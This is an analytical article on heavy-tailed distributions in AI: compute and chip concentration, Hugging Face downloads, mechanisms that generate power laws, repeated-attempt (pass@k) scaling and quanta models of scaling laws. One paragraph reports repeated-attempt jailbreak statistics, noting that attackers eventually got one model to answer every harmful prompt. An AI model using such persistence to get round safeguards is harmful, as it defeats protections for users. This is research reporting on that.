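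Because of this one-year limit, the results are a good guide to which new models people try but a poor guide to which models they depend on. Some companies probably still use a text classifier from 2019 because it works, and the filter removes all such use along with the automated downloads.

Bhandari and colleagues had a similar problem with dates. Their fine-tuning data leaves out GPT-2 and the BERT models (early language models from OpenAI and Google) because the recorded upload date for these models, 2 March 2022, was years after their release.

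A forecast in the same paper shows how uncertain download numbers can be. Bhandari and colleagues used the first 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1 to predict 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion downloads of all models over more than five years. R1 accounted for 2.8% of downloads of models created in the last of those years, or at most about 62 million. Different counting methods could explain some of the gap, but a factor of 20 suggests that Bhandari and colleagues also extrapolated an initial burst of interest much too far.

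Even perfect download counts would not measure use, because a company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers, and a student may download ten models without running any. Downloads are better evidence of which models developers try than of which models produce AI output.

### Which developers and countries produce the popular models

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face, and the top 100 developers for more than 90%. Longpre and colleagues report HHI values in 2021 of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but they seem to have swapped the two. The HHI for developers can hardly be above 0.36 if three developers together had at most 60% of downloads, and the HHI for countries must have been above 0.36 if American developers had more than 60%.

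Concentration then fell sharply. The 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, led many hobbyists and online communities to publish their own versions. By 2025, developers outside the top 20 had more than half of all downloads, up from about 20%. For these figures, Longpre and colleagues counted only models less than a year old and credited each download of an adapted model to the developer of the original.

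Concentration appears to have started rising again. The table shows each leading developer's share of downloads, without crediting adapted models to the original developer. The first pair of columns covers all models in the five-year period, with the one-year limit on age, and the second pair covers only models created in the last year of that period.

| Leading developers, all models | Share | Leading developers, models created August 2024 to August 2025 | Share |
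|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6.5% | lmstudio-community | 16.4% |
| stable-diffusion | 5.4% | deepseek-ai | 9.6% |
| Bingsu | 5.3% | comfy | 5.4% |
| lllyasviel | 4.7% | Qwen | 4.6% |
| Facebook (Meta) | 4.6% | stable-diffusion | 3.6% |

The shares of the ten largest developers in each group imply an HHI of about 0.02 to 0.03 for all models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the newer ones. Pooling several years explains some of this difference. Different developers led in different years, so a five-year total spreads the lead among them even if concentration stayed the same from year to year. Longpre and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen may be starting a new period of consolidation. This is plausible, but testing it requires comparing single years.

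The shares in the right-hand column also depend on who gets credit for a download. The account listed first, lmstudio-community, mostly publishes compressed versions of other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would remove the largest "developer" from the list and increase the shares of companies such as Qwen and Meta. Keeping the account is reasonable when studying who supplies the files, and crediting the original developers is reasonable when studying whose training decisions affect users.

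Models from American developers accounted for 27.5% of downloads across the whole period, but only 15.8% of downloads of models created in the last year. China's share was 6.3% overall and 17.1% for the newer models. Models from users with no known affiliation had the largest share in both cases, at 38.7% and 33.8%. If most of these users live in a few countries, the true geographical concentration is higher than these figures show. The figures are also based on where developers are, not where downloads come from.

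None of these results tests for a power law, because market shares and the HHI do not identify the shape of the tail.

### Tasks and customers

Records of what people ask AI systems to do come closer to measuring use. Anthropic sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models by task for its Economic Index. Use became less concentrated by task on Claude.ai, its website for individual users, where the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026.

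If total use of Claude grew by more than 26% over the three months, people used it more for those ten tasks too, although that use grew more slowly than use for other tasks. The percentages also depend on how finely Anthropic divides tasks. Splitting "fixing software errors" by programming language, for example, would lower the top ten's share without any change in what people do. A top-ten share can track concentration over time within one classification, but it cannot show whether the frequencies follow a power law.

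Another possible source is OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models through one interface and publishes rankings of how much each model is used. Longpre and colleagues considered using it but decided that its users and selection of models were too limited. Its rankings also favour models that customers can't easily reach another way, and understate the use of models from developers whose customers mostly connect to them directly.

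Concentration by task is also a poor guide to concentration by customer, since thousands of firms might use a model for the same task, or one firm might use it for hundreds. The number of large customers an AI developer has determines how much a single account can change its total traffic. A sudden rise in one task may come from one company's new product rather than a general change in demand.

The evidence about customers is clearest in the chip market, which has so few large buyers that their decisions can change the totals. OpenAI was Oracle's largest cloud customer in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the Nvidia computing power Oracle bought in the first three quarters of that year went to a single site built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas.

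## What makes these quantities so unequal?

Several simple processes could make compute, chips or downloads this unequal. Some produce a lognormal distribution and others a power law, and a small change to a process can switch its result from one to the other. The processes also have different implications for whether today's leaders will stay ahead, and these are often easier to test than the exact shape of a distribution.

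### Proportional growth

In proportional growth, sizes change by random percentages that do not depend on the current size. If $X_t$ is the size after $t$ steps and $F_t$ is the random factor at step $t$, then

$$X_t = F_t X_{t-1}, \quad \text{so} \quad \ln X_t = \ln X_0 + \ln F_1 + \dots + \ln F_t$$

Suppose a quantity $X_t$ is multiplied by an independent random factor at each step. Its logarithm is then a sum of independent random terms, which is approximately normal after many steps, so $X_t$ is approximately lognormal. The economist Robert Gibrat described this process around 1930. The standard deviation of the logarithm grows with the square root of the number of steps, so inequality keeps increasing.

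Adding a minimum size produces a power law instead. Mitzenmacher illustrates this in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* with a model of incomes by the economist David Champernowne. Each income range starts at twice the level of the one below. In each period, a person moves up one range with probability 1/3 and down one with probability 2/3, except that people in the lowest range stay there when they would otherwise move down. In the long run, half of the people are in the lowest range, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The share of people above a given income level halves each time that level doubles, which is a power law with a tail exponent of 1.

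Without the minimum, the same probabilities would cut the median income to about a thousandth of its starting value after 30 periods, and the distribution would approach a lognormal that keeps getting wider.

If the chance of moving up is $p$, the tail exponent is $\log_2((1-p)/p)$, which gives 0.58 for $p = 0.4$ and 1.58 for $p = 0.25$. The exponent is 1 when $p = 1/3$, where gains and losses cancel out on average. Gabaix, in *Zipf's Law for Cities*, uses a similar argument to explain why city populations have an exponent close to 1. If large cities all follow the same proportional growth process, the distribution of their sizes converges to one with that exponent. Perline and Perline (2015), in *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law*, point out that Gabaix's proof also needs a minimum city size.

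### Preferential attachment

In preferential attachment, popular items attract more new users because they are already popular. Mitzenmacher's example is the web. Each new page contains one link. With probability $q$ the link goes to a random page. Otherwise, each existing page's chance of receiving it is proportional to the number of links it already has. The number of links per page then follows a power law with tail exponent

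$$a = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

Older pages have a large advantage. With $q = 0.5$, a page that appeared when the web had a hundredth of its present pages would now have about 9 links on average, and only one page in 100 is that old. A page that appeared when the web had a ten-thousandth of its present pages would have about 99, and only one in 10,000 is that old. Pages with roughly ten times as many links are therefore a hundred times as rare, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. The exponent approaches 1 as $q$ approaches 0 but never falls below it.

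The statistician Udny Yule used a similar argument in 1925 to explain why a few plant genera contain so many species. Herbert Simon extended it in 1955 to cities, incomes, word frequencies and the number of papers scientists publish.

### Pooling items of different ages

A power law can also arise when a data set mixes old and new items. Suppose the number of items grows $h$-fold a year and the size of each item grows $g$-fold a year. Items a year older are $g$ times as large but only $1/h$ as numerous, so sizes follow a power law with tail exponent $\ln h / \ln g$. Mitzenmacher explains that if growth is also random, the middle of the distribution can look lognormal while the upper tail follows a power law.

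Training compute is different because newer models are both larger and more numerous. The following calculation is simple arithmetic based on the growth rates in Epoch AI's median scenario, not a result that Epoch published. Suppose that the number of models grows by 18% a year, the compute of each year's models grows 4.6-fold, and all models from the same year are exactly the same size. If the latest year has 100 models of size $M$, the pooled data look like this:

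| Years before the latest | Number of models | Size of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $M$ |
| 1 | 85 | $M/4.6$ |
| 2 | 72 | $M/21$ |
| 3 | 61 | $M/97$ |
| 4 | 52 | $M/448$ |
| 5 | 44 | $M/2{,}060$ |
| 6 | 37 | $M/9{,}470$ |

The sizes span almost four orders of magnitude, although there is no inequality within any year. Going back $y$ years divides the size by $4.6^y$ and the number of models by $1.18^y$. After smoothing out the yearly steps, the number of models in each factor of ten is proportional to $m^{0.11}$, where 0.11 is $\ln 1.18 / \ln 4.6$. Dividing by $m$ gives the density:

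$$n(m) \propto m^{-0.89} \quad \text{for } m \le M$$

This density is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but it simply stops at $M$ and has no Pareto tail.

This distribution has almost the same shape as those Kumar and Manning found within single years. Their density is proportional to $m^{k-2}$, so an exponent of $-0.89$ corresponds to an allocation gradient of $k = 1.11$, just above their range of 0.9 to 1.1. Seven years of identical models would therefore have a distribution much like that of one very unequal year.

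Kumar and Manning fitted each year separately, so growth over time can't explain most of their result. One year's growth would spread the sizes over a factor of about 4.6, but their size classes for 2023 cover a factor of 100,000.

### Training runs and chips

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, so proportional growth can only apply to the developer's budget. A successful model may bring in money for a larger one, but limited access to chips puts a ceiling on the next run. If Champernowne's income model had a ceiling as well as a minimum, and equal chances of moving up and down, every range would end up with the same number of people. A similar process for developers' training runs, each measured relative to the largest, would produce Kumar and Manning's $k = 1$.

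This explanation is only a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need compute estimates for successive runs by many developers to check whether growth rates depend on size. A simpler explanation is that university groups, start-ups and large companies have always had very different budgets. Epoch suggests that competition, access to compute and developers' strategies could change how many models come near the frontier, but it does not measure these effects.

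Economies of scale are a plausible cause of concentrated chip ownership. A company that needs millions of chips can spread the cost of designing its own across them, as Google and Amazon do, and may get better prices from suppliers. The five largest owners' share rose from 63% to 71%, which means that their holdings grew by a factor about 1.4 times as large as everyone else's. Under pure proportional growth, large owners would have no such advantage over small ones.

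That is weak evidence for economies of scale because it covers five companies for less than two years. These companies also had large revenues from older businesses, so they could have bought chips faster than others even if every buyer paid the same price.

### Downloads and derived models

Preferential attachment has an obvious mechanism on Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues note that users can sort models by downloads or likes, and that models near the top are easier to find. Software defaults and automated tests could have a similar effect by causing repeated downloads of models that are already well known.

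Wu and colleagues compared the top 10% of models in their sample with the bottom 80% and found that popular models had longer documentation and more code examples. Given one popular and one unpopular model, their best classifier ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes. Better documentation may attract users, but developers may also improve the documentation of models that are already popular, and data from a single day can't show which came first. The study also did not test whether rankings cause popularity.

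Derived models compare more closely with Mitzenmacher's web pages, because a developer who fine-tunes or compresses a model usually links the new version to the original. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) examined a network of 685,139 models linked in this way. It describes the number of direct derivatives per model as broadly consistent with a power law above a minimum of five, with an exponent of 1.92.

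If 1.92 is the density exponent, as is usual, the tail exponent is 0.92, which is lower than simple preferential attachment can produce. If 1.92 is itself the tail exponent, simple preferential attachment can produce it, provided about half of developers choose a base model at random. The gap between the data and the fitted law is $D = 0.0198$. A gap that size would be unremarkable if 1,000 models had at least five derivatives, but it would be strong evidence against an exact power law if 5,000 did.

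Bhandari and colleagues came closer to testing a process. They adapted a model of scientific citations to predict how many fine-tuned versions a base model will have. Differentiating their equation gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \lambda\,(c+1)\,f(t)$$

where $c$ is the number of fine-tuned versions so far. The term $c+1$ represents preferential attachment, $\lambda$ is the model's "fitness", or appeal relative to other models, and $f(t)$ describes how interest rises and then fades with age. The final number of versions is $e^{\lambda} - 1$, so modest differences in fitness have enormous effects. A fitness of 1 leads to about 2 versions, 5 leads to 147, and 10 leads to about 22,000. If fitness varied normally among models, the totals would be roughly lognormal. If it varied exponentially, they would have a power-law tail.

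The equation fitted most base models well, but some had sudden jumps that it could not reproduce. For a few of these, the estimated fitness exceeded 100,000, which would imply an absurd number of versions. Even the good fits are not strong evidence for preferential attachment, because the equation has three adjustable parameters for each model and cumulative counts are usually smooth. Many other curves would probably fit just as well.

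*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) also found that growth eventually slows. It traced how models on Hugging Face descend from one another and found that the ten largest families grew along S-curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This is hard to reconcile with preferential attachment alone, under which the oldest families should keep growing as new models arrive.

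### Do the leaders stay ahead?

The processes make different predictions about what happens to the leaders:

| Process | Distribution | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional growth | Lognormal that keeps widening | Large leads last a long time, but chance decides who has them |
| Proportional growth with a minimum size | Power law with a stable exponent | Leaders eventually fall back and others replace them |
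| Preferential attachment | Power law | The oldest items usually stay ahead |
| Preferential attachment with fitness and fading interest | Depends on how fitness varies | Newer items can overtake older ones |

In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that "the rich get richer" by comparing the 1,000 most-downloaded models at four dates between 2022 and 2024. About half of the list changed each time, with an average of about 510 models appearing for the first time at each update. The equivalent list for NPM, a large library of JavaScript software, gained an average of only 42 new packages. In total, 2,535 different models appeared on the Hugging Face list and 1,127 packages on the NPM list.

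Under simple preferential attachment, a model's monthly downloads would be roughly proportional to its past popularity, so new models would rarely catch up and the list would be much more stable than it is. The turnover fits better with a process in which interest in a model fades and newer models can be more appealing.

But turnover in the top 1,000 is a poor guide to turnover at the very top. Under the rank-size rule, the model in 500th place has only twice as many downloads as the one in 1,000th place, so any model in the bottom half of the list could drop out if its downloads halved, while the leader could lose 99% of its downloads and stay on the list. Many models that dropped out later returned, which suggests that some of the turnover came from temporary changes in downloads. The low turnover at NPM shows that a heavy tail does not always make such a list unstable, though NPM's download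 counts may fluctuate less for other reasons.

Jones and colleagues also compared downloads with the number of direct descendants for the 15,000 most-downloaded models. On logarithmic axes the slope was 0.15, so models with ten times the downloads typically had only about 1.4 times as many direct descendants. If developers chose base models in proportion to downloads, the slope would be close to 1. Automated downloads could have lowered the slope, but the result still suggests that developers want different things from a model they build on than from one they run. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most-downloaded model detects explicit images, while the one with the most direct derivatives is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

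A direct test of preferential attachment would compare how many derivatives each model already has with how many it gains in the following month. It would also have to separate the effects of popularity and quality, since a good model gains users steadily whether or not people notice its popularity.

Leaders in training compute have changed quickly too, from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to xAI's Grok-3 by mid-2025. Frontier compute grows so fast that no model can stay the largest for long, so these changes are weak evidence about the process behind them. It would be more informative to know whether the same developers keep producing the largest model, but there have been too few record-holders to tell.

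### Why the distribution does not reveal its cause

Simon and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot argued for years about why word frequencies follow a power law. Simon favoured preferential attachment, in which writers tend to repeat words they have already used. Mandelbrot thought languages evolve to convey as much information as possible for the effort involved.

But random typing gives the same result, as the psychologist George Miller showed in 1957. Suppose a monkey hits the space bar 18% of the time and otherwise hits one of 26 letters with equal probability. Each additional letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each word about 1/32 as likely. The frequency of the word at rank $r$ is then roughly proportional to $r^{-1.06}$, which is close to the pattern in English and corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.94.

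Incomes in Champernowne's model have an exponent of 1, and preferential attachment can produce exponents arbitrarily close to 1. So can a mixture of old and new items, if the number of items grows about as fast as the items themselves. Even a very precise estimate near 1 is therefore compatible with all three processes.

Mitzenmacher argues in *The Future of Power Law Research* that researchers should spend less effort proposing explanations for power laws and more on validating them and learning to control the systems involved. Hugging Face, for example, could test how much its rankings concentrate downloads by showing some users the usual ranking and others a random order. Downloads in the second group should be more evenly spread if rankings cause much of the concentration, but should change little if quality or software defaults matter more.

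## Are AI capabilities themselves heavy-tailed?

Capability has no natural unit, unlike chips or downloads, which can be counted. Benchmark scores are percentages, so they cannot exceed 100% and their distribution cannot have a heavy tail. Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index by fitting a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks. The index has no upper limit, but the size of a point is a convention. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Hours are a familiar unit, and the best models' horizons have grown exponentially.

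Suppose five successive models have time horizons of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. The mean is 68 minutes, the median is 16, and the best model accounts for 75% of the total. The base-2 logarithms of these horizons are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which are evenly spaced, with a mean and median of 4. The best model is therefore far ahead of the rest only when horizons are measured in minutes rather than logarithms.

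A change of unit can create a power law. If each extra point on some index halves the share of models that exceed it, the scores follow an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed. But 2 raised to the score then has a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1, and 4 raised to the score has one with an exponent of 0.5. Asking whether capability is heavy-tailed across models therefore makes sense only for a stated unit, and the answer may reflect the choice of unit more than differences between the models.

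Researchers can say more about how difficult different problems are for one model. They can let the model try each problem many times to estimate its probability of solving that problem on a single attempt, a measure that doesn't depend on an arbitrary scale.

### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$, which falls exponentially as $n$ grows. With $p = 0.1$, this chance is 35% after 10 attempts, 12% after 20 and 1% after 44.

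With repeated attempts, the average failure rate across a benchmark falls much more slowly than failure rates on individual problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined data from two earlier studies in which average failure fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. They confirmed that failure on each individual problem fell exponentially, and traced the difference to a minority of problems with very low success rates.

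Suppose that the density of success rates near zero is $f(p) \approx C p^{b-1}$, where $C$ and $b$ are positive constants. For small $p$, $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$, so for large $n$

$$\text{average failure} = \int_0^1 (1-p)^n f(p)\,dp \approx C\int_0^\infty e^{-np}\,p^{b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,n^{-b}$$

The last step substitutes $z = np$, which factors $n^{-b}$ out of the integral and leaves the constant $\Gamma(b)$. Less formally, the problems still unsolved after $n$ attempts are mostly those with a success rate below about $1/n$. The share of problems with a success rate below $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, so the unsolved share is proportional to $n^{-b}$.

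Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, average failure follows a power law for large $n$ only if the density of success rates has this form near zero. If every problem has the same success rate, average failure instead falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes an intermediate case in which very hard problems exist but are so rare that failure falls faster than any power of $n$.

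The average failure rate after $n$ attempts is also the probability that a randomly chosen problem needs more than $n$ attempts. Unlike most scaling laws, this one therefore describes a distribution. It is the survival function of the number of attempts needed, and $b$ is the tail exponent. If $b$ is at most 1, the mean number of attempts needed is infinite. With $b = 0.3$, each halving of the failure rate takes $2^{1/0.3}$, or about ten, times as many attempts.

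### The fits on mathematics problems

For mathematics, Schaeffer and colleagues used records of 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark by models in the Pythia family, a set of open language models of different sizes. They fitted the curve

$$-\ln(\text{average success}) = A\,n^{-b}$$

The left-hand side is almost equal to the failure rate when failure is rare. The table gives their fitted exponents, with success rates and multiples calculated from the fitted curves.

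| Model (parameters) | $b$ | Success on one attempt | Success within 10,000 attempts | Multiple of attempts that halves a low failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% | 36 |
| 160 million | 0.280 | 0.14% | 61% | 12 |
| 410 million | 0.286 | 0.40% | 67% | 11 |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 0.43% | 74% | 9 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 | 1.7% | 83% | 8 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.348 | 1.4% | 84% | 7 |
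| 12 billion | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% | 7 |

The gap between models also depends on the unit of measurement. The largest model succeeds 50 times as often as the smallest when each gets one attempt, but only about 3.3 times as often when each gets 10,000.

A model's average success rate on a single attempt is a very poor predictor of its success over many attempts. If the 12-billion-parameter model had a 1.6% chance on every problem, it would have less than one chance in ten million of failing 1,000 times in a row, but the fitted curve gives an average failure rate of 27% after 1,000 attempts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives limits on success within $n$ attempts from a single success rate that depends on training compute. These limits are correct for one problem, but calculating them from a benchmark's average success rate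 would greatly overestimate the benefit of more attempts.

The exponents rise with model size, which suggests that larger models have fewer extremely hard problems relative to merely hard ones. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a similar effect of training in a simplified linear model. But the evidence for a power-law tail is much weaker for the smallest Pythia models. The theorem applies when failure is low, and the 70-million-parameter model still fails on about 74% of problems after 10,000 attempts. Its curve may look straight on logarithmic axes without being evidence about the density near zero. Even for the largest model, the fitted failure rate drops below 40% only after about 300 attempts, so the tail can be observed only over a roughly 30-fold range in the number of attempts.

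The sample is also only 128 problems, so a tail exponent of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.03 even if every problem lies in the tail. The difference between the smallest and largest models is much larger than this error, but a difference such as 0.348 versus 0.370 may mean little. The Pythia models are also far weaker than current ones, so their exponents can't be used to estimate those of frontier systems.

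In the second set of data, on attempts to make models answer harmful requests, the pattern held for every model but one, with fitted exponents from 0.256 to 0.492. The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was not among the models tested on mathematics. Attackers' average failure rate against it fell faster than any power law. They succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no extremely resistant prompts to slow the decline.

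Schaeffer and colleagues do not know why so many sets of problems have the required spread of difficulty. They suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a wide range, and that researchers are more likely to report striking patterns such as power laws. Both explanations are plausible and make it risky to treat $b$ as a property of the model alone. For example, removing the hardest problems from a benchmark would change the curve even though the model's capabilities stayed the same.

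### Predicting the result of more attempts

Running ten thousand attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to extrapolate from fewer. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes works badly. The points are not independent, as with other survival functions. The curve also may not follow a power law, or may follow one only after many attempts.

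The last problem can be serious. Suppose the average failure rate after $n$ attempts is $0.8/n + 0.1/n^{0.2}$. The rate falls from 90% after one attempt to 14% after ten, mostly because the first term shrinks. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts 0.4% after 1,000 attempts, but the actual rate is 2.6%, because by then the second term accounts for nearly all the failures.

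Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the number of successes on each problem. They also devote more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, since easy problems provide little information about the tail. In tests on mathematics, programming and safety prompts, this method's predictions came closest to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. Straight-line fits sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier distribution-fitting method from Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated success after many attempts.

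This success depends on the beta distribution being roughly right. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that $n$ attempts per problem determine only the first $n$ moments of the distribution of success rates (the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^n$). Adding problems makes the estimates of these moments more precise, but does not determine the higher moments, which affect results at larger numbers of attempts. In one of their examples, two distributions give identical results for 64 attempts per problem, however many problems there are, but with more attempts the failure rate falls as a power law under one and eventually falls exponentially under the other.

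If a model's success rate is 1 in 1,000 on one problem and 1 in 100,000 on another, it will almost certainly fail at both in 16 attempts. An evaluation of that size can hardly distinguish the two problems, but in 1,000 attempts the model has a 63% chance of solving the first and a 1% chance of solving the second.

Singh and Singh calculated the resulting uncertainty from public records of 10,000 attempts per problem by two sizes of Llama 3. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts was 183 times the lowest for the smaller model on MATH, and 2,612 times the lowest for the larger one. The smallest ratio across the four cases they studied was 1.5. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty on MATH fell to about 3%. These figures assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a real evaluation would be less certain.

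The beta distribution predicted failure poorly on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, because one of the 127 problems was far harder than the rest. The model solved that problem only 13 times in 10,000 attempts, and each of the others more than 20% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the average failure rate was therefore about 0.2%, almost all of it from the one hard problem. A smooth distribution fitted to the 126 easy problems is unlikely to predict such an outlier, and Singh and Singh found that the beta forecast underestimated failure by a factor of at least 85.

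The average failure rate on a finite benchmark can't keep following a power law as attempts increase. It must eventually either fall exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest problem the model can solve, or level off because the model can never solve some problems. It may not be possible to tell from records of attempts which will happen. On CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, the model had no successes on 87 of 140 problems in 10,000 attempts. It may be able to solve some of those 87 once in a million attempts and others never.

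### Do rare skills explain scaling laws?

The same mathematics may explain why a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a very simple learner that memorises every item it sees and makes an error only on new ones. If item $i$ appears with frequency $\theta_i$, the expected error after $D$ training examples is

$$\text{error} = \sum_i \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^D$$

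The factor $(1-\theta_i)^D$ is the chance that the learner has never seen the item, just as $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that a model has not solved a problem. But here each item counts in proportion to its frequency, so an item that rarely appears in training also rarely appears in the test.

Suppose that the item at rank $i$ has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. After $D$ examples, the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies above about $1/D$, which are those up to a rank proportional to $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. The total frequency of all items beyond rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. Combining the two gives

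$$\text{error} \propto D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha = 1$, four times as much data halves the error. If $\alpha = 0.1$, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much. The frequencies themselves have a tail exponent of $a = 1/(1+\alpha)$, so the exponent of the learning curve is simply $1 - a$. (*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which extends Hutter's model to repeated attempts, gives the learning exponent as $1/(1+\alpha)$. This appears to be a mistake, and for $\alpha = 0.1$ it would mean that about twice as much data halves the error.)

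Other frequency distributions produce different learning curves. If a finite number of items are all equally common, error falls exponentially. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, error is proportional to $1/D$, which is also a power law. A power-law learning curve therefore doesn't show that the frequencies follow a power law, although Hutter points out that the exponents in large neural networks are usually well below 1. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), researchers studying human work such as debugging, assembly and repair independently derived the same formula. This agreement shows that the mathematics is natural, but not that neural networks learn this way.

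Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the idea to skills instead of memorised items. They make three assumptions:

1. What a model learns consists of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks.
2. Models learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequencies with which prediction requires the quanta follow a power law in rank, proportional to $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

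A model that has learned the first $r$ quanta then has an avoidable error proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, error is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the model's size. If every quantum requires the same number of training examples, error is proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, as in Hutter's model. The exponent for data, $\alpha_D$, should therefore be related to the exponent for parameters, $\alpha_N$, by

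$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha_N}{1+\alpha_N}$$

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether the sum of three specific bits was odd or even. Networks learned subtasks quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and these jumps averaged out to a smooth curve. The error fell broadly as predicted, with exponents of about 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, which the researchers had built in.

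### The evidence from language models

The test on real language models is much less conclusive. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 for the six smaller Pythia models in their study, but a seventh, larger model did not fit the curve. With that exponent, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many parameters. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the quanta should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of $-1.083$.

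To estimate those frequencies, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 words or word fragments that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped the ones for which small changes to the model's parameters would have similar effects on the prediction, assuming that these used the same skill. One group involved continuing numerical sequences. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about $-1.24$, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

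This result is roughly compatible with the theory, but many other results would have been too. A slope between $-1.04$ and $-1.44$ corresponds to $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.44. Under the theory, halving the error could then require anywhere from five times to over 30 million times as many parameters. The sample also includes only predictions that the smallest model already gets right, so it contains little information about rare skills. Most groups consisted of predictions of the same word, and since word frequencies already follow an approximate power law, the group sizes might partly reflect how common the words are instead of skills.

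The assumption of separate skills is also doubtful. On most words, predictions improved at several model sizes rather than in the single jump the simple theory implies. Michaud and colleagues suggest that each of these predictions uses several skills, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

Other theories explain scaling laws without assuming power-law frequencies. One treats a neural network as an approximation to a smooth function of $d$ variables. Covering the space with a grid of $N$ points gives an error proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, so an exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 12 dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that if error is a sum of many terms that shrink at different rates, the slowest-shrinking term will dominate after enough training, and the total may look like a power law.

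*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the power-law frequencies, but in its "Domino" model skills are learned one after another, each taking about the same time. In the quanta model, rarer skills take longer. The Domino model therefore predicts the same exponent for training steps as for parameters. The paper suggests that this prediction fits published results better, but does not claim that the model fully describes scaling.

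Language models are poorly suited to testing the quanta model against the Domino model because their scaling exponents are small. If the parameter exponent is 0.083, the quanta model predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps and the Domino model predicts 0.083, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. In the artificial task, where $\alpha = 0.4$, the predictions are 0.29 and 0.4, so experiments on data with larger exponents would be much more informative.

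Board games offer another test, in which researchers can count positions directly instead of inferring hidden skills, as they must in language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that when AlphaZero, a game-playing program, plays Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of board positions follow a power law in rank. But a position is not the same as a skill, since one skill may apply to thousands of positions.

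Real skills may also depend on each other. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with one in which layers of hidden rules generate the data. Learning these rules follows an S-shaped curve because performance improves little until the learner has enough data to infer them. If skills build on each other in this way, an AI system might learn a rare task earlier than the task's frequency suggests because it combines several common skills, and might learn a common task later because it requires a rare skill.

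### Performance on rare tasks

If the quanta model is right, a skill that is ten times rarer in the training data takes ten times as many training examples to learn. With a parameter exponent of 0.083, it also takes a model about 8.4 times as large. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast new capabilities by estimating how often each skill would help prediction in the training data. Nobody can yet do this reliably, because it requires identifying the skill in advance and knowing how many examples it needs.

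A smooth scaling law is little help in predicting which individual skills a model will learn. If a skill matters for one prediction in a million, learning it reduces the average error by about a millionth of the improvement on that prediction. The average could therefore follow its expected curve almost perfectly whether or not the model gained a rarely needed but important ability.

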